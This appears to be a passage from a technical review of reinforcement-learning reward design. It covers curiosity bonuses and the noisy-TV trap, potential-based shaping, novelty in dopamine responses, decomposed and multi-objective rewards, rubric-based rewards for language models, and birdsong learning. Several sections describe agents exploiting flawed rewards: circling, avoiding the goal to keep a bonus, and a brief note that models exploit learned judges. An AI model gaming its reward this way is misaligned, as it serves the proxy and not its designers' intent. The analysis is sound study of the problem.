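Suppose a lever gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, the agent's estimate is 0.5, and κ is 0.4. Either reward differs from the estimate by 0.5, so the learning rate is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the estimate moves up or down by 0.1. The estimate will keep jumping around 0.5 however long the agent practises, but this noise doesn't give the agent a reason to prefer the random lever.

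Prioritised replay instead uses surprise to choose which past experiences an agent learns from again. Many agents store their experiences and reuse them for learning, a method called experience replay. In the basic version, the agent draws stored experiences with equal probability. In the prioritised version, it draws those with large prediction errors more often, for example with a probability proportional to |δ|.

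This can distort values as well as speed up learning. Take a lever that pays 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, so its true value is 0.1. When the estimate is 0.1, the error is 0.9 for a win and −0.1 for a loss. Wins are nine times rarer but have nine times the priority, so they make up half of what the agent replays, and the estimate rises. It stops changing, on average, when

0.1 × (1 − V)² = 0.9 × V², so V = 0.25

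The agent now values the lever at two and a half times its true value, although nobody added a bonus to the reward. The usual remedy is to shrink the updates from experiences that the agent replays too often and enlarge the others. When the estimate is 0.1, each win would count for a fifth of its normal amount and each loss for 1.8 times its normal amount, so the average change would return to zero.

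Salience can safely control the speed of learning only if that speed does not depend on how good the outcome was. The flashing lever meets this condition because it flashes regardless of how much reward it delivers. The Pearce-Hall rule largely meets it too, because it sets the speed using surprise from earlier trials.

Prioritised replay is only a loose counterpart of attention, since it acts on memories rather than on what the agent is sensing. Experience replay also does not closely resemble replay in the brain. According to Subramanian and colleagues, the hippocampus tends to replay events in the order that an internal model predicts, and sometimes plays out routes the animal has never taken.

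### The trap of the unpredictable screen

Curiosity bonuses are a popular form of exploration bonus. The agent trains a world model, a network that predicts what it will observe next, and receives the size of the prediction error as a bonus. This design is attractive because the bonus should fade without a schedule as the agent's predictions for each place improve.

A curiosity reward based on prediction error does not fade where the world is random. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can never predict the exact image, so it keeps receiving this reward for watching the leaves, even though they are irrelevant to it. The paper's remedy is to predict only the features of the image that the agent can control or that can affect it.

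The standard example of the problem is a television that shows random pictures. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by putting a television in a virtual maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel, and found that this kind of randomness can be a problem. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that the feature-based remedy does not help here, because an agent with a remote control does affect what is on the screen. The 2018 paper adds that errors also persist without true randomness when the world model is weak or lacks relevant information. Still, the curious agents in that study learned to play many Atari games without any other reward, so the bonus works well in some settings.

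In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) measured the damage in a grid of 900 cells. Each cell shows a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid each cell's pattern is fixed, and in the other half it is random on each visit. The agent starts on the edge of the random half and has 35,000 steps to learn the patterns. The table gives the world model's final error on the predictable cells, averaged over five runs.

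| What earns the agent a bonus | Final error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it moves at random) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Fall in error after one training step | 2.94 |
| Cells with few visits | 5.59 |
| Unfamiliar positions | 2.22 |
| Unfamiliar pictures | 6.84 |
| Prediction error minus the estimated unavoidable error | 1.86 |

A model that predicts "half black, half white" for every pixel has an error of √200 × 0.5, or 7.07. The agent with the ordinary curiosity bonus therefore learned nothing useful about the predictable half. It soon spent all its time among the random cells.

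The two "unfamiliar" rows use random network distillation, in which one network learns to copy the output of another that never changes. The bonus is the copying error, which is large for inputs the network has rarely seen. This bonus fades with repeated visits if it is computed from the agent's position, but not if it is computed from the picture, because each random picture is new.

In the last row, a second network, the critic, learns how much error remains after training in each cell, and the agent's bonus is

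bonus = present error − error that will remain

On a random cell both terms are close to 7.07, so the bonus is about zero. The critic came within 5 per cent of 7.07 after about 400 steps, long before the world model had learned the predictable patterns. It seems easier to learn that something is unpredictable than to learn to predict everything else.

The poor result of the bonus for rarely visited cells is harder to explain. The bonus treats all cells alike, but so does moving at random, which did much better. Moving at random is an unusually strong baseline here because the grid has no walls, so the agent easily wanders into the predictable half. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested their method outside this grid, where the agent's only task was to learn the patterns.

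### Shaping by potentials

Designers often add rewards for progress as well as for novelty, a practice called reward shaping. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) cites a well-known failure from 1998. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. For a step from s to s′, the agent receives

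bonus = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

With γ = 1, a cyclist who moves from a potential of 3 to one of 5 gains 2, and loses 2 on the way back, so a full circle earns nothing. Over a whole run the bonuses add up to

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

Each later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave only −φ(s₀), provided the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1. The agent's actions cannot change its starting state, so the bonuses cannot change which policy is best. They can still speed up learning, because the agent receives feedback on its progress before it reaches the goal.

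This suggests a fourth design for the levers. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with such a bonus makes the same updates as an agent without it whose value estimates start at the potentials. The designer can therefore draw attention to the flashing lever by starting its estimate at 0.5 and the dull lever's at 0. With a learning rate of 0.1 for both, the dull lever's estimate overtakes the flashing lever's after eight presses of each, and no bonus is left over.

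A perfect potential would be the value function of the best policy, V. The agent's total reward at each step would then be r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the TD error. This is zero, on average, for the best action and negative for any worse one, so the agent could choose well by looking one step ahead. A designer who knew V would have little need to train an agent, but *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) develops methods in which an expert who knows the best policy and its value function designs rewards that speed up another agent's learning. Here the reward signal contains learned value, which makes reward and value function less distinct but doesn't change the agent's goal.

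### Potentials for novelty

An ordinary potential cannot express novelty, because it gives each state a fixed value, while a room is new only on the first visit. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) solves this by letting the potential depend on everything the agent has experienced.

One proposal divides the worth of an agent's situation into two parts. The value of opportunity is the reward the agent could expect from its present position if it had learned nothing so far. The value of information is how much its experience adds to that. Finding a stretch of maze empty can have high value of information, because the agent then knows to search elsewhere. Random pictures on a television have none, since they don't help the agent get reward. A curiosity bonus fails because it rewards prediction errors whether or not they lead to useful information. A bonus for accurate predictions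 can also fail, by keeping the agent in front of a blank wall, which is easy to predict.

In one experiment, an agent faces 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried, and γ is 0.9. After the agent has tried k levers, a new lever brings a bonus of 0.9(k + 1) − k and an old one brings 0.9k − k, so the bonus for a new lever is always 0.9 higher. Once the agent has tried every lever, each pull brings the same bonus of −10, which gives the agent no reason to prefer one lever to another. The agent tried more levers than it would have without the bonus, then settled on the rewarding one. Another agent received a bonus for varied behaviour instead and kept switching between the rewarding lever and the others.

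Lidayan and colleagues prove that such a bonus leaves the agent's final policy close to the best one if the potential never falls and has an upper limit. The number of levers tried meets both conditions.

They also tested a standard problem in which a car in a valley has to back up one slope to gather enough speed to climb the other. The car loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal. With an added reward for distance from the bottom of the valley, the car at first climbed higher, but later it avoided the goal to keep collecting the reward. Using the same distance as an ordinary potential neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because the car lost its bonus whenever it rolled back. The best potential was the greatest distance the car had reached so far, smoothed over time. With it, the car learned to reach the goal sooner than without any bonus.

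### Bonuses in the dopamine response

Kakade and Dayan used the same two kinds of bonus to explain why dopamine neurons respond to new stimuli. In one experiment, a cat heard a new tone many times, and one of its dopamine neurons responded with a burst of firing followed by a dip below its usual rate.

If novelty enters the reward, the prediction error is δ = R + novelty + γV′ − V. This produces a burst that shrinks as the tone becomes familiar. A dip can follow the burst, but only after a few trials, when the cat expects a larger novelty reward than it gets. If novelty is a potential, the error is positive when the potential rises and negative when it falls back, so the dip should appear on the first trial. The published recordings do not show the first trials clearly enough to decide between these two accounts.

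Monkeys give up juice to see changing images, which suggests that novelty is part of their reward. A bonus based on a fixed potential would not make a monkey give up juice for new images indefinitely, because the monkey would later lose the bonus it first gained. However, Kakade and Dayan warn that the guarantee behind potentials may fail if the potential shrinks as a stimulus becomes familiar.

If the brain learned from the early sensory burst alone, a bright light would act like the permanent bonus on the flashing lever. The burst would act like a potential if the later dip cancelled it exactly, but the cancellation is probably imperfect, so the brain may slightly overvalue intense events.

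### What driving agents attend to

Motivational salience comes from value, so an agent should not need a separate bonus for it. It should learn to attend to whatever affects its reward. Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, looked for this in three simulated driving agents with the same network design and training data but different reward functions:

- The basic reward is −1 for a collision, for leaving the road and for running a red light.
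- The minimal reward adds −0.2 for leaving the planned route and +0.2 for making progress.
- The complete reward also adds +0.2 for a comfortable ride, −0.1 for speeding, and a penalty of up to 0.2 that grows as a possible collision gets closer than 1.5 seconds.

Each network receives 280 inputs and gives each one an attention weight, with the weights adding up to 100 per cent. The table shows how the agents divided their attention on average.

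| Reward function | Planned route | Road layout | Other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 7.1% | 63.2% | not reported |
| Minimal | 33.5% | 42.7% | 4.2% |
| Complete | 16.4% | 52.1% | 5.6% |

The agent that received no reward for following the route attended little to it. The agent penalized for near collisions attended more to other road users, often from the start of a drive, before any danger appeared. Its attention to them tended to rise with the risk of a collision.

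The evidence has several weaknesses. The researchers tested the basic agent on only three drives, compared with 50 for the others. They examined one trained network per reward function, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of the result. In quiet moments, the complete agent watched other road users 151 per cent more than the minimal agent did, but that average covers only the 16 of 26 drives in which it watched them more. In the other ten, it watched them no more than the minimal agent did.

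Benabdelouahad and colleagues also write that attention to the route depends on the navigation terms in the reward. That fits the basic agent, but the minimal and complete rewards have identical navigation terms, and attention to the route still fell by half between them. The shares of attention must add up to 100 per cent, so each share depends on the whole reward. Other road users gained only 1.4 of the 17.1 percentage points that the route lost, so most of that attention went to things other than the danger the new penalty addresses.

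Even so, the study suggests that a designer can influence attention through value. A reward for looking at other cars would have the same fault as the permanent bonus on the flashing lever, because the agent could collect it without driving any better. (Attention weights also do not necessarily show what determined the agent's decisions, as the study acknowledges.)

### Two senses of "decomposition"

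The driving reward is a sum of terms, and engineers call splitting a reward signal into such terms "reward decomposition". Suppose the car with the complete reward is making progress (+0.2) and riding comfortably (+0.2), but is 0.75 seconds from a possible collision (−0.1). Its reward is 0.3. The terms share one unit, so a gain in comfort can make up for a small increase in danger. (The next section covers agents that learn about such terms separately.)

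Schultz breaks down an event rather than a number, and the components do not add up to a total. In this scheme, all the terms of the driving reward belong to the value component. Each term also involves the sensory component, because calculating it requires measuring speed or distance.

An agent can therefore divide its processing into components without dividing its reward, or the reverse. A chess program whose only reward is for winning still has to perceive the board and select which moves to examine. A reward function with ten terms can train an agent that has no attention mechanism. So evidence that the brain processes the sensory and value components of juice at different times is not a reason to split an agent's reward into a sum of terms.

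Novelty is the one case where the two senses overlap, because an exploration bonus is a term in a sum and also represents a kind of salience. Monkeys trade juice for new pictures, so a reward function modelled on them would need such a term.

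## Agents trained on several separate rewards

The driving agents in the previous section had rewards with several terms, but each agent learned only from the total. A designer can instead give an agent the terms as a reward vector and have it learn a separate forecast for each. People may then be able to see why the agent made a choice, and the agent may explore better and adapt faster when its priorities change. Each of these gains depends on how the agent learns and combines its forecasts.

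### One estimate for each part

In the simplest scheme, the reward signal is a sum of n parts:

r = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

For each part k, the agent learns an action value Qₖ(s, a), which estimates how much of that part it will collect from now on if it takes action a in state s. It then adds the estimates for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Its goal is the same as if it learned only from r, but each Qₖ can be much easier to learn than a single action value for r.

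van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a grid of 100 cells. Five pieces of fruit, each worth 1, lie in five of ten possible places. The best route depends on the agent's position and on which fruit is left, which makes about 64,000 combinations. The estimate for one piece of fruit can depend on only 200, because it needs only the agent's position and whether that fruit is still there.

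An agent with ten separate estimates, one for each fruit, learned faster than a single-reward agent with the same network. The first agent improved further when the researchers gave each estimate only the inputs relevant to its fruit, but the same change to the single-reward agent's network made that agent worse.

They also built an agent for the video game Ms. Pac-Man, with a separate reward for every pellet, fruit and ghost. It scored 25,304 points, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier program. A standard single-reward agent given the same object positions scored 2,423. But the agent with separate rewards also had separate knowledge of each maze, a hand-set penalty for touching ghosts and two exploration bonuses, so we can't tell from its score how much splitting the reward helped. The fruit task is better evidence of the effect of splitting, although it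 is much simpler.

### Adding up incompatible plans

Suppose an agent reaches a junction where turning left pays 1 to part A and turning right pays 1 to part B. It can take only one turn, so the junction is worth 1. In van Seijen and colleagues' basic method, each part's estimate moves towards

rₖ + γ × (the highest Qₖ in the next state)

The estimate for each part k of the reward assumes that the agent will do whatever is best for part k from then on. At the junction, the estimate for A assumes the agent will turn left, while the estimate for B assumes it will turn right. With γ = 1, the two estimates for entering the junction add up to 2. If another door gives an immediate reward of 1.5, the agent still chooses the junction and gets only 1.

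*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, reports an example of this in a small grid with gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. The agent stood next to a treasure worth 15, which would end the episode, but it walked into a wall until time ran out. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting one step lowers the treasure estimate only from 15 to 14.85. Waiting also keeps the gold estimate above zero, because the agent could still fetch gold. If the gold estimate is above 0.15, walking into the wall therefore has a higher total estimate than taking the treasure, and this remains true at every step.

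The remedy is to evaluate all the parts under the same future behaviour. The agent first finds the action a⁺ with the highest total in the next state, and each estimate then moves towards

rₖ + γQₖ(next state, a⁺)

At the junction, if a⁺ is "left", A's estimate for entering is 1 and B's is 0, so the total is correct. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that this method finds the best policy and the correct estimate for each part when the values are stored in a table and the usual conditions on learning hold. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) describes a later deep-learning method that uses the same shared action.

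Another option is to evaluate every part as if the agent will move at random. Van Seijen and colleagues found that this worked better in the fruit task, and they also used it in Ms. Pac-Man. The estimates can then be added correctly because they all assume the same behaviour, but the total is the value of moving at random, not of choosing well. If turning left at a junction gives a reward of 1 and turning right gives −1, the junction is worth 0 to an agent that turns at random and 1 to an agent that can choose. This difference matters less in a maze full of pellets, where an action that brings a randomly moving agent closer to food usually does the same for one that chooses its moves.

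### Readable reasons

With one estimate per part, a person can compare two actions part by part. Suppose a lunar lander fires its main engine when it could have drifted, and its estimates for firing differ from those for drifting as follows:

| Part of the reward | Advantage of firing |
|---|---|
| Avoiding a crash | +6 |
| Staying close to the landing pad | +3 |
| Staying upright | +1 |
| Main-engine fuel | −4 |
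| Side-engine fuel | −1 |

A single-reward agent would show only the total, +5. Juozapaitis and colleagues also shorten such lists by finding the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages add up to 5, and avoiding a crash outweighs them on its own. The shortened explanation is that firing makes a crash less likely, which matters more than the fuel.

Such explanations are only as accurate as the estimates they are based on. In the treasure example, the explanation for walking into the wall would be "more gold", although the agent never went to get any. This forecast was misleading, but the researchers could see from it what had gone wrong, which a single total would have hidden.

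*Explaining reinforcement learning to mere mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such explanations help non-experts. The 124 participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Some saw bars for each type of expected reward, some saw maps of what the agent attended to, some saw both and some saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. One reason may be that the bars show what the agent expects but not why. If a lander mistook a crater for flat ground, its bars would show a high value for a safe landing and would not reveal the mistake.

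### Changing priorities without relearning

*Reward Bases*, the model of dopamine described earlier, uses separate estimates to adapt to changing needs. For an animal that needs food and water, the value of a state is

V(s) = m(food) × V(food, s) + m(water) × V(water, s)

where each m is the present strength of a need. Each V keeps learning from its own reward, whatever the needs are at the time.

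Suppose a place offers 1 unit of food and 4 of water. To a hungry animal with weights of 1 for food and 0.2 for water, the place is worth 1.8. If the animal becomes thirsty and the weights change to 0.2 and 1, the formula immediately gives the new value, 4.2. An agent that had stored only the total would still value the place at 1.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate would reach about 3.4 after ten more visits. The model could also explain the behaviour of the salt-deprived rats described earlier, because the prediction of salt stays the same and only its weight changes.

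However, the stored estimates describe the agent's old behaviour. Suppose a hungry agent can choose between two doors. The left door leads to 1 unit of food and 0.2 units of water. The right door leads to a room where the agent must choose between 0.5 units of food and 1 unit of water. While hungry, the agent goes left, and whenever it explores the right-hand room it takes the food, so its water estimate for the right door is 0.

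If the agent now needs only water, its estimates are 0.2 for the left door and 0 for the right, so it goes left and misses the full unit of water in the right-hand room. If it had started in that room, it would have chosen the water. Re-weighting corrects only the next decision, because the estimates are still based on the later choices the agent would have made under the old weights.

Van Seijen and colleagues' basic method would do better here. Its water estimate for the right door is 1, because it assumes that the agent will then take the water. Assuming the best actions for each need separately therefore gives the right answer when only one need counts. Using a shared policy does so for the weights the agent trained with, but neither approach is reliable for a new mixture of needs.

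A designer can also train a set of policies in advance, each for different weights, and switch between them. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents whose rewards come from several teachers with conflicting preferences. The method learns one reward function per teacher, then trains a group of policies that weight the teachers differently, and people choose the policy they prefer. In four simulated control tasks, such as closing a drawer or running, it came closer than rival methods to matching an agent with access to the true rewards. Training a set of policies avoids the problem with the two doors, because each policy has learned a whole course of action for its own weights, but the designer has to train all of them.

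### One module for each bodily need

The evidence on exploration comes mainly from agents that have to keep several bodily needs satisfied. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) placed an agent in a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. The agent had four internal levels, each with a setpoint of 5, which started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 at every step. It could see only the cells next to it and had 30,000 steps in which to learn and stay healthy.

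One agent learned from a single reward, the fall in Keramati and Gutkin's drive. The other had four modules, each a separate network that learned from the fall in the drive for one need. It added up the four modules' values for each action and took the action with the highest total.

Both agents explored by starting with random moves and gradually reducing them to one move in a hundred. The single-reward agent did better the longer this reduction took, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent did equally well however long it took. Even when only one in a hundred of its moves was random from the start, it matched or beat the best single-reward agents.

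Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the modules themselves make the agent explore. When the agent goes to one corner for water, the food module also learns about the places on the way. As the agent's water level rises, another need becomes more urgent, and the agent goes somewhere else to meet it.

In a second test, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20 halfway through, far above anything the agents had experienced. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, but the single-reward agent did not and showed no clear recovery.

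The comparison was fair in some respects. The two agents had the same number of adjustable parameters, about 1.09 million, and the researchers chose the discount factor that suited the single-reward agent best. But the two agents did not have the same reward. With the constants used in the study, the single reward is the fall in

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

where each d is the distance of one level from its setpoint. The modules' rewards add up to the fall in d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄². At the start, every d is 4.5. Reducing one of them to 3.5 gives the modular agent 8 in total but the single-reward agent only about 3.3, because the other deficits reduce what the improvement is worth.

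The difference is much larger in the second test, where one level is fixed at 20, which is 15 away from its setpoint. Suppose two of the other levels are at their setpoints and the agent reduces the last deficit from 2 to 1. The module for that need receives 4 − 1 = 3. If the formula for the single reward still includes the fixed level, the single-reward agent receives √50,641 − √50,626, or about 0.03. It would have received 3 before the change, so its reward for meeting that need is now about 90 times smaller. This could explain much of its failure, even if having one learner is not itself a weakness. A better control would be a single-reward agent that receives the sum of the modules' rewards.

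The first test is less open to this objection, because no level was fixed at an extreme value. But the rewards still differed, and a reward with many parts does not by itself make an agent explore well. The Ms. Pac-Man agent had a separate reward for every object, yet it performed very poorly without added exploration. The modular agent may keep moving because its needs rise and fall, whereas a pellet's reward stays the same until the agent eats it.

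Each module also estimated future reward by assuming that its own best actions would follow, so the sum of the estimates can be too high, as at the junction. The discount factor of 0.5 limits this error, because a reward five steps away counts for only 3 per cent of its full amount. The same design could do worse in a task that needs long plans.

The follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports similar advantages in more environments and finds that modular agents cope better as the number of needs grows. Hamidi and Deacon cite both studies to support keeping objectives separate. The studies support this as a way of learning, but they are not evidence that one number cannot express the goal, since the single-reward agent also learned to keep its levels near their setpoints.

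### Choosing a balanced policy

The agents described so far add up their estimates, sometimes with weights, which is called linear scalarisation. In the earlier example, the delivery robot had three routes, which scored (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and safety. No weights selected the balanced (4, 4) route, and alternating between the other two gave a better average of (5, 5).

If the balanced route scored (6, 6), it would beat alternating, and equal weights would select it. In general, if no set of weights selects a policy, some mixture of other policies does at least as well on average on every objective. Linear weights are therefore enough when only averages matter and the agent can mix policies.

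Whether only averages matter depends on what the designer is trying to balance. Suppose the designer judges the robot by the lower of its two scores. There are two ways to apply this rule over many trips:

| Behaviour | Lower of the two average scores | Average of each trip's lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate between the extremes | 5 | 0 |
| Always take the balanced route | 4 | 4 |

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of measure "scalarized expected returns" and the second "expected scalarized returns". The first suits a company that has to meet yearly targets for speed and safety. Customers who each order one parcel are better served by the second, because someone whose parcel arrives quickly but broken gains nothing from a neighbour's slow, intact one.

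The second measure is easier to train on, because the robot can compute the lower score after each trip and use it as an ordinary reward. This measure also always has a best policy that involves no randomness. The first measure is harder to train on, because a single trip does not show how well the averages are balanced. For example, a robot that alternates perfectly between the extreme routes still gets a lower score of 0 on every trip.

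The policies in *LEMUR* have the same limit as other linear methods. Each policy maximises a weighted sum, so people who want the (4, 4) route would not find it among them, however many weights the researchers tried.

### Several criteria for language models

Developers train language models on several criteria at once, such as whether an answer is correct, clear and safe. A list of such criteria is called a rubric, and another language model often scores the answers against it. (The next section covers learned judges and how models exploit them.) In a common training method, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the developer combines each answer's scores into one number. Training then makes an answer more likely if its number is above the group's average.

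Adding the raw marks can give one criterion far more influence than the developer intended. Suppose four answers are each marked 1 or 0 for correctness and out of 10 for style. The last two columns show how far each answer is above or below average, first with the raw marks added up and then with each criterion rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1 within the group.

| Answer | Correct | Style | Raw sum | Rescaled sum |
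|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | −1.5 | −0.26 |
| B | 1 | 6 | −0.5 | +0.37 |
| C | 0 | 9 | +1.5 | +0.26 |
| D | 0 | 8 | +0.5 | −0.37 |

With raw marks, training discourages both correct answers and encourages both wrong ones, because the style marks vary more. Rescaling the marks helps B, but the wrong answer C still ranks above the correct answer A. Rescaling gives correctness and style equal influence, which is itself a choice of weights. If correctness counts double after rescaling, the totals become +0.74, +1.37, −0.74 and −1.37, and both correct answers rank above both wrong ones.

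Rescaling can also magnify trivial differences. If the style marks were 7.0, 7.1, 7.0 and 7.1, rescaling would turn a gap of 0.1 into a gap of 2, as large as the gap between a right and a wrong answer.

*EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to write research proposals using a checklist of nine items. A judge model marks each item as met or not met. Five items are primary: grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, handling of risks, and method. The other four concern layout, writing, innovation and length. The paper describes the reward as lexicographic, meaning that the primary items take priority. As printed, the formula is:

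- If the proposal meets at least four primary items, the reward is the number of primary items it meets.
- Otherwise, the reward is the number of all items it meets.

A proposal that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones therefore gets a reward of 7. If the model improves it to meet a fourth primary item, the reward drops to 4. A perfect proposal gets 5, so the highest reward goes to a proposal that fails two of the most important items. Counting each primary item as 5 points and each secondary one as 1 would avoid this, because four secondary items could never make up for a missing primary one.

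The paper tested the models on 96 research questions. Each model wrote a proposal, then revised it after reading the judge's criticism of every item it had failed. The reported pass rates add up to the average number of primary items met, out of five.

| Model | First draft | After criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 1.08 | 2.68 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 1.45 | 3.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.24 | 2.98 |
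| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.21 | 3.37 |

Training helped the small model, whose first drafts met more primary items than those of much larger models. After criticism, DeepSeek-V3.2 did better overall, mainly on feasibility and method. DeepSeek-V3.2 also scored these results and may have favoured its own proposals.

The flaw in the formula probably had little effect on first drafts, because few of them met four primary items, and the reward for the rest was simply how many of the nine items they met. The flaw may have mattered more for revised proposals, which the training also rewarded, but the pass rates do not show whether the model learned to stop at three primary items.

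Criticism raised the untrained model's score by 1.6 checklist items, whereas training raised the score of its first drafts by less than 0.4. The checklist was therefore more useful for telling the model what to fix than for rewarding it. This is a practical reason to keep criteria separate, because a total score does not show which items a proposal failed.

GX-Chen and colleagues also use several reward functions, but to keep a model's answers varied. Suppose 51 per cent of people who ask for a poem want a funny one and 49 per cent want a sad one, but their requests do not say which. A model trained on the average reward should always write a funny poem. Their method instead draws one reward function at random, has the model write several answers, and counts only the best one.

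With two answers, and a probability p that each is funny, the expected score is

0.51 × [1 − (1 − p)²] + 0.49 × [1 − p²]

The first bracket is the chance that at least one poem is funny, and the second is the chance that at least one is sad. The score is highest at p = 0.51, so the model keeps writing both kinds. Writing both resembles alternating between the robot's extreme routes, and it makes sense when people can see several answers and choose one. Someone who receives only one answer is slightly more likely to be satisfied by a model that always writes funny poems.

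### More settings and more errors

An agent with separate rewards still needs a rule for combining them, such as a set of weights, and finding a good one can take a lot of trial and error. The Ms. Pac-Man agent first used a weight of −1,000 for ghosts. It reached about 10,000 points and then got worse with further training. When only a few pellets remained, the values for avoiding ghosts outweighed the values for eating, so the agent struggled to finish levels. The researchers fixed this by rescaling the values for scoring points to lie between 0 and 1 and changing the ghost weight to −10.

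A designer who writes a single reward also has to choose weights, as with the driving rewards. Keeping the parts separate makes the weights easier to inspect and change but does not show which weights are right. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, point out that moral objectives usually have no common scale, so the result of combining them depends on the units. If a designer measures delay in seconds instead of minutes and keeps the same weight, delay counts sixty times as much. A designer can instead offer people a set of policies with different trade-offs, but somebody still has to choose one.

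Separate objectives can also make it harder to learn from people's judgements. A person who compares a fast, risky drive with a slow, safe one may be unable to say which is better. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats "I can't compare these" as a useful answer, because it shows where objectives conflict. But the paper proves that with two or more objectives, any model that handles such answers sensibly leads to a non-convex learning problem. Training can then settle on an estimate that no small change improves, even though a better one exists.

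Finally, every extra estimate can be wrong. If an agent adds up 100 estimates that are each typically off by 0.1, the total is typically off by 1 when the errors are independent, and by 10 when they all have the same sign. The agent also tends to pick actions whose errors happen to be positive, because it chooses the action with the highest total. Splitting the reward helps when each part is so much easier to learn that its estimate becomes far more accurate, as in the fruit task. It is less likely to help when every part depends on the whole state, because the agent then has to solve the same difficult problem several times.

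## Rewards that are learned instead of written by hand

Designers wrote most of the rewards described so far. Animals have rewards that no designer wrote, and some researchers want artificial agents to learn theirs too. "Learned reward" has at least four meanings, and evidence about one often has little bearing on the others.

| Meaning | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Worth passed on by prediction | The value function, during one life | Money |
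| A reward function shaped by evolution | The reward function, over many generations | Sugar for a hungry animal |
| An internal standard acquired in life | Part of the reward function, during one life | A young bird's memory of another bird's song |
| A model of human judgement | A network that computes the reward signal | The score for a chatbot's answer |

Money is a secondary reward, valuable because of what it predicts. Any agent that learns a value function has learned rewards of this kind, even if its designer wrote the reward function by hand.

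Curiosity seems to be a primary reward that evolution built in. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues argue that it isn't a learned reward like money, even though exploring often leads to food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that connection. Animals will also keep working for a chance to explore, whereas a cue that predicts food stops motivating them unless food keeps following it.

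### A bird that scores its own song

A young male zebra finch usually memorises the song of an adult male, its tutor, by the age of 35 days. It then practises until its own song settles at about 90 days. Nobody feeds it for a good copy, so, as *Correctness is its own reward* puts the problem, the bird has to construct an internal reward function. The simplest version would be

reward = −(distance between the sound just sung and the remembered sound)

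The rule "match the song you memorised" is presumably innate, but the song itself is learned. Two brothers with different tutors would share the rule but find different sounds rewarding.

In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues tested whether dopamine signals the result of this comparison. While adult finches sang, a computer played a 50 ms snippet of sound over one syllable slightly less than half the time, so the bird seemed to hear itself make a mistake. Of 125 midbrain neurons, 17 responded to the errors, including 13 of the 14 confirmed to project to Area X, the part of the bird's basal ganglia that deals with song. Firing in the 17 neurons fell by an average of 75 per cent after a distorted syllable, and rose by 77 per cent when the syllable could have been distorted but wasn't.

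In another test, the computer distorted one syllable 49 per cent of the time and a second syllable 20 per cent of the time. If a clean syllable is worth 1 and a distorted one 0, a clean rendition should produce an error of +0.49 for the first syllable and +0.20 for the second. Firing rose by 67 and 22 per cent respectively, which fits well. The dips in firing after distorted syllables fit less well, because they were about the same for both syllables and should have been larger for the rarely distorted one.

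When the researchers played recordings of distorted and clean songs to birds that were not singing, the neurons responded to both in the same way. The added sound counted as an error only when the bird was singing, so the birds were not simply reacting to a sound they disliked.

Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, followed six young finches as they learned to sing and compared each attempt at a syllable with the previous 11. Dopamine in Area X rose after attempts that were closer to the bird's eventual adult version and fell after attempts that were further away. Over the next few hundred attempts, the song moved towards the variants that had come with more dopamine. Adrienne Fairhall, one of the researchers, says in the Simons Foundation's *Singing Finches Tell Us How Dopamine Levels Guide Adolescent Learning* (2025)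 that dopamine "seems to be directing the song".

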